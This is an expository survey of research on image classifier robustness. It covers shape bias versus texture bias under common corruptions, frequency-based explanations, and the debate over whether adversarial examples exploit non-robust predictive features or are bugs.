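In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) raised shape bias without using stylized images. They converted photographs into edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that keep contours and discard texture. They used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained most networks first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. During the second stage, they also replaced the mean and standard deviation of each feature with random values when the network processed ordinary photographs, to discourage the use of texture.

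All the networks ended with about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so clean accuracy cannot explain their differences under corruption. The team counted how often each network named the shape or the texture in 100 cue-conflict images. The table below gives the shape bias calculated from those two counts, and its last column averages over all 15 corruptions and five strengths.

| Altered pictures used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
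|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary photographs) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias compared with ordinary training, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. The blended pictures, which keep some natural texture, produced a network that was less shape-biased but slightly more robust than the one trained on stylised photographs. Adding painted styles to the edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 10 points. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the varied styles cause the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product.

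They also describe the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. It did give more shape answers (46 against 34), but the ratio was lower (75% against 94%). Another test supports their ranking. When they cut pictures into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-trained network recognised 28% of the pictures and the stylised one 36%, so the edge-trained network depended more on the overall arrangement. But in two of the four other networks they tried on the 20 classes, the edge-trained version gave fewer shape answers than the stylised one.

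The comparison with ordinary training is more reliable. In all five networks, including ResNet-50 and two non-ResNet designs, training with edge maps increased the number of shape answers and lowered accuracy under corruption by 0.5 to 7 points. In a partial repeat of the experiment on 200 classes, training on edge maps before stylised photographs raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but cut accuracy under corruption from 52.4% to 47.7%.

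An advocate of the shape explanation could reply that edge maps teach the wrong kind of shape. A network trained on thin, clean lines may come to rely on them, and noise or blur can hide them. A network that recognised an object's broad form might do better. The edge-map results don't rule this out, but they show that a higher shape bias, as researchers usually measure it, isn't enough to make a network robust.

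Two further results fit the team's suggestion that the best training pictures vary a lot in appearance while staying close to natural images. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, so the variety doesn't have to come from exotic-looking pictures. Networks did worse when the blend was almost entirely stylised edges or almost entirely photograph.

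They also tested whether an ordinary network lacks the features it needs under corruption or just fails to use them. They froze all the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scaling and shifting that its normalisation layers apply to each feature. Adjusting these on blurred training images raised accuracy on blurred test images from 43.0% to 77.3%, and doing the same with speckle noise raised accuracy from 61.3% to 82.7%. The method needs examples of the corruption, so it is not a practical fix, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from how the network weights features it already has. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found information about shape in networks that classify mostly by texture.

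### When reliance on shape helps and when it hurts

The 15 corruptions damage different aspects of an image, so an average over all of them can hide cases where relying on shape hurts performance. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of manufactured objects. They made one network shape-biased by replacing about half of its training pictures with edge maps or similar outline images, and the other texture-biased by replacing about half with pictures cut into 16, 64 or 256 pieces and shuffled.

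The shape-biased network was more accurate on average (45.6% against 41.3%), and much more accurate under Gaussian noise (32.1% against 23.4%) and fog (54.6% against 43.6%). The texture-biased network was more accurate under zoom blur (50.8% against 44.2%) and elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally (60.5% against 56.6%). It was also more accurate under the other three kinds of blur, though by only 0.3 points for defocus blur.

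These gaps widened in a second experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues altered photographs more gently. They trained one network on changes of colour and tone, which leave shape intact, and another on rotations, shifts and slants, which affect shape more than texture. Under motion blur, the network trained on spatial changes scored 66.9%, and the one trained on colour and tone scored 50.9%. A network trained on both had the best average, 61.5%, against 58.1% for colour and tone alone and 55.4% for spatial changes alone.

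Shape was also more useful for some objects than for others. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on pictures reduced to either shape or texture and tested them on corrupted versions. The networks trained on shape were more accurate on manufactured objects (34% against 19%), but those trained on texture were slightly more accurate on animals (28% against 25%). Reliance on texture therefore isn't clearly a source of brittleness for animals.

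*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained on images altered in different ways. As shape bias rose, robustness to changes of style usually rose too, but robustness to noise fell. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the shape-biased network was more robust to noise. The comparison across alterations is only a correlation, but the disagreement suggests that shape bias alone is a poor guide to how well a network will handle noise.

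In a second experiment, Sawada and colleagues tried to increase reliance on shape without changing any filters. They made the network's pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring responses, draw on positions spaced further apart, and again retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs but fell by 0.9 points on sketches and 12.8 points on dog breeds. They inferred the shift towards shape from these gains and losses and did not measure it on conflict images. Because the last layer was retrained on each dataset, the experiment also tests how well features transfer to a new task, which is different from robustness to kinds of images the network was not trained on.

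Geirhos and colleagues found that adding stylised pictures to ordinary training images makes networks more robust. Qiu and colleagues reproduced this finding on their 128 classes, where stylised training cut the ImageNet-C error from 79.2 to 63.0 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 25.0% to 43.4%. They caution that the painted styles resemble those in the sketch and rendition tests. On ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. AugMix, which mixes several simple alterations of the same picture and uses no paintings, lowered the ImageNet-C error slightly more, to 61.3. The edge-map experiments contradict the general causal claim in the title of Geirhos and colleagues' paper, that a greater shape bias improves robustness.

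### Frequency as an explanation of corruption robustness

If shape bias doesn't decide which corruptions a network can handle, something else must. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked at the scale of the patterns that a corruption changes. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad, gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail such as hair or sharp edges. Natural pictures have most of their energy in the low frequencies. For a corruption C applied to a picture x, the team measured

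high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² ÷ ‖C(x) − x‖²,

where C(x) − x is the change to the picture, H keeps only the high frequencies of that change, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared pixel values. Noise has a high share. Fog and reduced contrast have a low one.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and tested them on corrupted versions of the pictures. One network was trained on pictures with random noise added, and another underwent adversarial training. A third had a filter in front that removed high frequencies from every picture. The last was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image changes that its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and four of the corruptions.

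| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| With random noise | 94% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| With high frequencies removed | 92% | 74% | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

Noise training and adversarial training helped against noise and blur but hurt under fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this trade-off to a shift towards low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail loses little accuracy when noise obscures it, but relies more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs. The filter removes fine detail without any noise in training and produces the same trade-off, which supports this explanation. On ImageNet, training with random noise also raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45%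 to 70% and lowered it under fog from 57% to 47%.

Frequency may also explain why networks trained on stylised pictures and networks trained on edge maps both struggled with blur, even though blur leaves an object's broad form in place. Blur removes high frequencies, and the edges in a line drawing are high-frequency patterns, so a network that learned shape from sharp edges can be shape-biased and still lose its main cue when a picture is blurred. None of the shape studies tested this directly.

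The frequency account fails one of the tests that Yin and colleagues set for it. They trained a network on pictures containing noise with the same energy as fog at each frequency. Its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although it should have risen if matching frequencies were enough. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because natural pictures carry most of their information in low frequencies. The frequency account therefore works best for corruptions that mainly affect fine detail.

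*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive vary with the dataset, training method and architecture. Biasing a network towards low frequencies isn't a general remedy, since *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports that a bias towards high frequencies correlates with better generalisation.

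Fine detail, like texture in general, can be a core feature, but some of the fine detail that predicts labels means nothing to people. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures stripped of nearly everything except the highest frequencies. The remaining patterns are almost invisible to people unless amplified, yet the networks classified more than half of the pictures correctly.

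## Training on fragile patterns that people cannot see

Yin and colleagues showed that networks can classify pictures by fine detail that people barely see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks exploit such patterns. They argue that these fragile patterns help with ordinary pictures, so a network trained only for accuracy will use them and become vulnerable as a result. Other researchers had tended to attribute adversarial examples to defects in the trained network, such as overfitting, which better training might fix.

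### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all pictures. Below, E[…] is the average over pictures and labels from the distribution D.

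- A feature is **ρ-useful** if E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. It tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful** if E[the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. Here an attacker picks, for each picture, the allowed change that pushes the feature furthest against the true label.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

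In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on features that an allowed change to the image can reverse.

A feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose each picture consists of 100 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0.3 × y and a variance of 1, where y is the label, either +1 or −1. A single number has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a standard deviation of just 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.6 against the label, which is less than each number's standard deviation of 1, the mean of the average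 moves from 0.3 × y to −0.3 × y, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a rule for features that are weighted sums of the inputs. Usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus the size of the allowed change times the feature's sensitivity. After rescaling, the average of the 100 numbers has a usefulness of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 3.16 to a shift in every input. Under the attack, which allows a change of 0.6, its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.6 × 3.16 = −0.95.

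Each picture could also have one more number, with an average of 3 × y and a variance of 1. A classifier that uses only this number is right 99.9% of the time, and still 99.2% of the time after a shift of 0.6. The classifier with the lowest possible error combines all 101 numbers and makes about one mistake in 100,000 pictures, compared with about one in 740 for the classifier that uses only the added number. But when the attacker shifts every number by 0.6, the combined classifier is right only 34% of the time. Minimising the ordinary error therefore selects the more vulnerable classifier, even though a robust one with 99.9% accuracy is available.

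The definitions also cover some features that Ilyas and colleagues did not intend. Goh combined a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label, and the combination counted as useful but non-robust. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) calls the definition vacuous. He argues that for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real pictures, so every distribution has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions don't fully capture the intuitive idea, and rely on their experiments to exclude these cases.

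### Removing fragile features from the training pictures

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on pictures without them should give a more robust network. Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them out. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. This length is the square root of the summed squared changes to a picture's 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by a little over two of 255 brightness steps.

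For each training picture, the team recorded the responses in the robust network's last hidden layer, on which its decision depends. They then took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same responses. They gave this rebuilt picture the label of the first one. The features that the robust network uses should predict the label as well as before. Everything else in the rebuilt picture comes from the random one, so it should have no systematic link to the label. This assumes that the adjustment does not change features that the network does not use, which the team could not guarantee.

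They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Accuracy on normal test pictures | Under attack, changes up to 0.25 | Under attack, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
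| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The training pictures clearly matter, because ordinary training gave 48.2% accuracy under the weaker attack with one set and 4.5% with another. The result also held when the new network's architecture differed from the filter's. But training on the rebuilt pictures gave only part of the robustness that adversarial training achieves. Ilyas and colleagues attributed some of the gap to imperfect generalisation. Under the weaker attack, the new network correctly classified 77% of its own training pictures, 62% of new pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48% of normal test pictures.

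Other teams found that the gap widens under different attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks designed to avoid overestimating robustness. They measured about 19% accuracy against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, not far below the original 21.9%, but about 12% when the attacker could instead change every pixel value by up to 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on rebuilt pictures kept 42% accuracy against changes of up to 3/255 per value but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83% and 61.6% for adversarial training.

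Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone are not enough and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the network trained on rebuilt pictures goes back to using fragile features. When they used that network as the filter for a second round of rebuilding, the results mostly looked like the randomly chosen starting pictures, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. A robust pattern can consist of many fragile ones, and ordinary training does not stop a network from detecting the robust pattern through its fragile parts.

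### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether a model can learn a task from fragile patterns alone. Ilyas and colleagues built the training set as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original pictures.
2. They assigned each picture a new target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that all dogs might become "frog".
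3. They altered each picture by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, in 100 steps, to make the network classify it as the target.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target, trained a new network on the resulting set and tested it on normal pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as frogs, for example. Only the tiny alteration to each image fits its label. If these alterations just exploited quirks of the first network, a new network trained on this set would learn nothing about real frogs.

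| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, and the team allowed larger changes there, up to a length of 3. Its scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Nothing in the relabelled sets makes "dog" the most common label, so this strategy probably doesn't explain the results, but the scores would still depend heavily on the dog images.

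The permuted labels are a more demanding test than the random ones because visible features reliably predict them, whereas those features have almost no link to random labels. For example, the shape of a dog reliably goes with the label "frog", so a network that learned this rule would fit its training set but misclassify normal pictures of dogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network instead gave the true label for 43.7% of normal test pictures and the permuted label for 16.2%. It relied more on the fragile patterns, even though visible ones also fitted its training labels.

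As a control, the team used an adversarially trained network to make the small alterations. That network doesn't respond to fragile patterns, so the attack should not insert them. A new network trained on these pictures with permuted labels gave the true label for 5.8% of normal pictures and the permuted label for 65.5%, so it had learned the visible features.

The permuted set also addresses Goh's mixed features, which combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. An attack on such a feature would reverse the fragile part and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label, so a network trained on those pictures should fail on normal ones.

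Several groups have repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with permuted ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon obtained 46.8% and 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). With permuted labels, Nakkiran found 33.2% when he limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image and 23.7% when he limited how much each pixel value could change. Under the per-pixel limit, the network gave the permuted label more often (40.4%) than the true one. All of these accuracies are above chance, but how much a network relies on fragile rather than visible patterns depends on the set-up.

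Nakkiran also points out that an attacker could use the experiment's method to sabotage a network. Because the class names are arbitrary, the attacker could keep the correct labels, make invisible changes to the training pictures and cause the trained network to confuse the classes systematically. Going by the original CIFAR-10 results, the network would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time.

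### Leakage from robust features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper with the team's replies. Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the small alterations also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the team labels pictures at random and shifts each one towards its label, cats labelled "cat" have a value of 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" 0.9, while dogs labelled "cat" have −0.9 and dogs labelled "dog" −1.1. The average is 0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A network can learn the right rule from this faint difference in a robust feature.

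With permuted labels this can't happen, because all cats are labelled "dog" and have the value 0.9, all dogs are labelled "cat" and have −0.9, and the feature still strongly predicts the wrong answer.

Goh measured the leakage using ten features from a linear classifier that is provably robust to changes of up to 0.25. A linear model trained on the random-label set with only these features scored 23.5% on normal test pictures. Goh compared this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. His features come from CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%, so leakage accounts for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. Testing more complex robust features might reveal more leakage. On the permuted set, the same method scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that the random-label result should be interpreted with caution, but that non-robust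 features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with permuted labels.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He therefore regards the earlier experiment with altered pictures as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that such errors carry information about the features a model uses. A moderately accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second model can learn that association from the wrong label.

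This reply is convincing, but it means that success with wrong labels does not by itself show that invisible features exist, since a green background is visible. The evidence for fragile features is that the alterations are small and the labels contradict everything visible, taken together.

### Why attacks transfer from one network to another

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture or training sample. According to the feature account, networks that learn the same task from similar data use similar fragile patterns, so reversing a pattern they share misleads all of them.

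Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the permuted set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it, as measured by accuracy on normal pictures, were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is a modest correlation across only five architectures, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

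Li and colleagues found that whether attacks transfer between networks depends more on how the networks learn than on their architecture. Attacks transferred well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3, all trained on labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained on labels and networks trained by other methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Training two networks on the same data therefore isn't enough to make them vulnerable to the same attacks.

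### A theorem about two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. Each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the two clouds have opposite centres but the same spread, which can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The best classifier measures differences relative to this spread. A step of 0.05 is small in a direction where members of a class typically vary by 1, but very large where they typically vary by 0.01. Yet the step uses up the same amount of the attacker's limit in every direction.

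The first theorem gives the extra loss an attacker can cause when larger changes are penalized more. For a fixed total variance, this loss is smallest when the cloud has the same spread in every direction, so that the attacker's and the classifier's measures of distance agree. Non-robust features correspond to the narrow directions, where a step that is small by the attacker's measure is large by the classifier's. A second theorem shows that adversarial training against changes of limited Euclidean length finds the right centres but treats the narrow directions as wider than they are. The classifier therefore gives these directions less weight, even though they help with ordinary pictures.

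Whether the average of the 100 numbers in the example counts as robust also depends on which changes people decide to call small. The spread in this example is the same in all directions, so there is no mismatch of the kind the theorem describes. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.6 can still reverse nearly every answer, because those shifts add up to a Euclidean length of 6, the distance between the two class centres. An attacker limited to a small Euclidean length could do little.

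The theorem is about idealised clouds of points, so it cannot show that photographs have narrow directions of this kind. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Adversarial examples that carry no learnable signal

A network can also have weaknesses that do not correspond to any predictive pattern. Nakkiran looked for such cases by changing the attack. The standard attack alters a picture to lower the loss for the target label t on one network f. His version also keeps the picture correctly classified by ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. It minimises

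L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where x′ is the altered picture, y is its true label and L is the loss.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the standard attack succeeded against f 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of the attacks also worked on a new network. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the attacks transferred. He then repeated the experiment with permuted labels. A network trained on his adversarial examples gave the correct label for 2.5% of normal pictures and the permuted label for 75.9%. A network trained on the standard ones was 23.7% accurate. The network trained on Nakkiran's examples had learned from the visible features and nothing useful from the alterations.

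Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile direction. The pictures are either all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the examples. A simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel value. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost all test pictures. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability in this task comes from overfitting to wrong labels. Other theories also explain adversarial examples without predictive features, for instance by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

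Ilyas and colleagues had already written that their findings don't exclude other causes. Engstrom and colleagues argue that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also use fragile features. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. They also take Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the attacks that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a network could learn nothing useful.

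### How many attacks rely on shared features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each kind of attack occurs. For each network under attack they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights. They then calculated, for every successful attack,

score = the change in the four networks' combined prediction from the original to the altered picture ÷ the typical difference between their predictions for normal pictures of the two classes.

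A score near 1 means that the other networks also classify the altered picture as a different class, so the attack has changed a feature that the networks share. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network has the weakness, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". For CIFAR-10 networks, the table shows the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the error much.

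| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, bugs account for most successful attacks when the change to the image is tiny and for almost none at 8/255. Attacks at 3/255 already cut the network's accuracy to 3.7%, and about 40% of them were bugs. In adversarially trained networks, bugs still account for more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255.

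Crawford and colleagues found support for the distinction in a separate test, in which they applied the usual random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to altered pictures. Standard adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, but 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the true label, which suggests that they depend on a precise arrangement of pixels. Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but did not make shared features harder to alter. The change needed to alter one averaged 0.013 per pixel value with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

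The proportions depend on the cut-off researchers choose. For the weakest attack on an ordinary network, the share of bugs is 23% with a cut-off of 0.01, 51% with 0.05 and 64% with 0.10. Crawford and colleagues describe the two kinds as points on a spectrum. The score also can't separate patterns in the data from weaknesses caused by the architecture, because all five networks share one design.

The proportions also don't measure how much vulnerability would remain if networks stopped using fragile features, because the attacks in the table follow whichever route lowers the loss fastest. Nakkiran's attack, which avoids shared features, succeeded about as often as the standard one, so an attacker who lost one route could often use the other.

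### Whether other ways of learning can use these features

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They took pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network by Ilyas and colleagues' method, which should contain only features that network uses. They then trained networks on these pictures in four ways. One used labels, and the other three learned without labels by matching differently altered versions of a picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They fitted a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

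On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.31 for the pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network and 0.79 for those rebuilt with an adversarially trained one. The first set worked well only for the method that used labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to a meaningless mark planted in the pictures of one class.

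The result undermines the idea that any learner will pick up these features from the data. The features may still meet the definition of usefulness, which requires only that they predict labels. Training without labels gives a network little reason to learn a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. Networks trained without labels also have fragile features of their own. Li and colleagues built a dataset from the fragile features of the network trained to match altered versions of an image. Training on this dataset with the same method gave 60% accuracy, while training on it with labels gave only 19%.

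### Whether fragile features are spurious

Springer and colleagues tested whether some fragile features belong to the object itself. They distinguish fragile patterns that are independent accidents of the dataset from those that are small parts of robust patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on the relabelled sets, so that the networks should rely on fragile features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, where only robust features should predict the label. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

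Accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures was 21% to 23% with random labels, against 10% for chance. With permuted labels, which rule out leakage, it was only 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, the permuted-label network scored 22% to 24%, against 11% for random guessing, though an uneven mix of classes could make that baseline too low. Springer and colleagues conclude that networks learn fragile parts of robust patterns. The margins are small, so the experiment is better evidence that such features exist than that attacks mostly exploit them.

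A feature can help a network classify new pictures and still be spurious. The networks trained on relabelled pictures scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (permuted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that Recht and colleagues collected separately, so the patterns these networks learned are more than accidents of the training sample. But grass also helps identify cows in new pictures, even though it is a spurious cue.

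Whether a fragile pattern is spurious depends on what makes the label true, and in these datasets that standard is human. People label a picture "cat" because they recognise a cat, and a pattern too faint to see can't have influenced them. The pattern may still come from something that did influence them, such as the cat's fur, or it may come from the camera. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people choose both the measure of similarity that limits the attack and the features they want a network to use.

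Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods for explaining a network's predictions will hide some of the features those predictions depend on if they show only features that make sense to people. A heatmap over a cat's face could look reassuring even though the network is responding to a faint pattern within the face.

The relabelling experiments concern deliberate attacks, where the evidence that fragile features matter is strongest. Fragile features can be core or spurious, and the experiments do not separate the two kinds, so they cannot show how much fragile features contribute to failures on unaltered photographs. Studies of adversarially trained networks address that question more directly, because these networks rely less on fragile features and researchers can check whether they rely more or less on backgrounds.

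## Explanations of adversarial examples that need no fragile features

Researchers have also attributed adversarial examples to the near-linear arithmetic of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training images, the training algorithm, or the way networks store features. None of these explanations requires fragile patterns in the data. If one of them is the whole explanation, a network that used only core features could still fail under attack, and its failure would not be evidence that it relied on spurious features.

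### Small changes that add up

Early speculation blamed adversarial examples on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its input values. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. This raises the score by

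ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or ε × m × n if the weights have an average size of m. The shift grows with the number of inputs n, although no single value changes by more than ε.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, the weights all have size 0.01, and the attacker changes each value by one brightness step, 1/255. The changes add up and move the score by 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015, 388 times less. An attack can therefore change the model's prediction even when random noise of the same size does not.

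Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into an attack on networks. The attack treats the loss as linear around the picture and, in a single step, moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they set ε to a quarter of the full brightness range, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable. The error rate rose to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a network with piecewise-linear units. After training with random noise of the same size, the network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked pictures, depending on the type of noise. The linear argument predicts this, since random changes to the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture move the score about 28 times less than the attack does.

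*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Networks with piecewise-linear units divide the space of pictures into regions and apply a different linear function in each. The original picture and its attacked version lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper calls this a falsification of the linear account, which seems too strong. Goodfellow and colleagues' account requires the network to be only roughly linear, and the path between two pictures can cross many boundaries while the network's slope changes little.

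Ilyas and colleagues also object that some attacks succeed where the network is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linear behaviour doesn't make vulnerability inevitable either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on adversarial examples, its error under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though that attack takes only one step and is a weak test of robustness.

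The linear account is compatible with fragile features. The classifier described earlier that averages 100 weak signals is linear, and the attack on it uses the same arithmetic. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, but not whether the weights follow predictive patterns or accidents of training. The experiment with relabelled pictures suggests that many weights follow predictive patterns, because a new network learned from the alterations to recognise unaltered pictures.

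### Errors that are never far away

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) attributes adversarial examples to a small error rate combined with high-dimensional geometry. Its test task is to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version with radii of 1.0 and 1.3.

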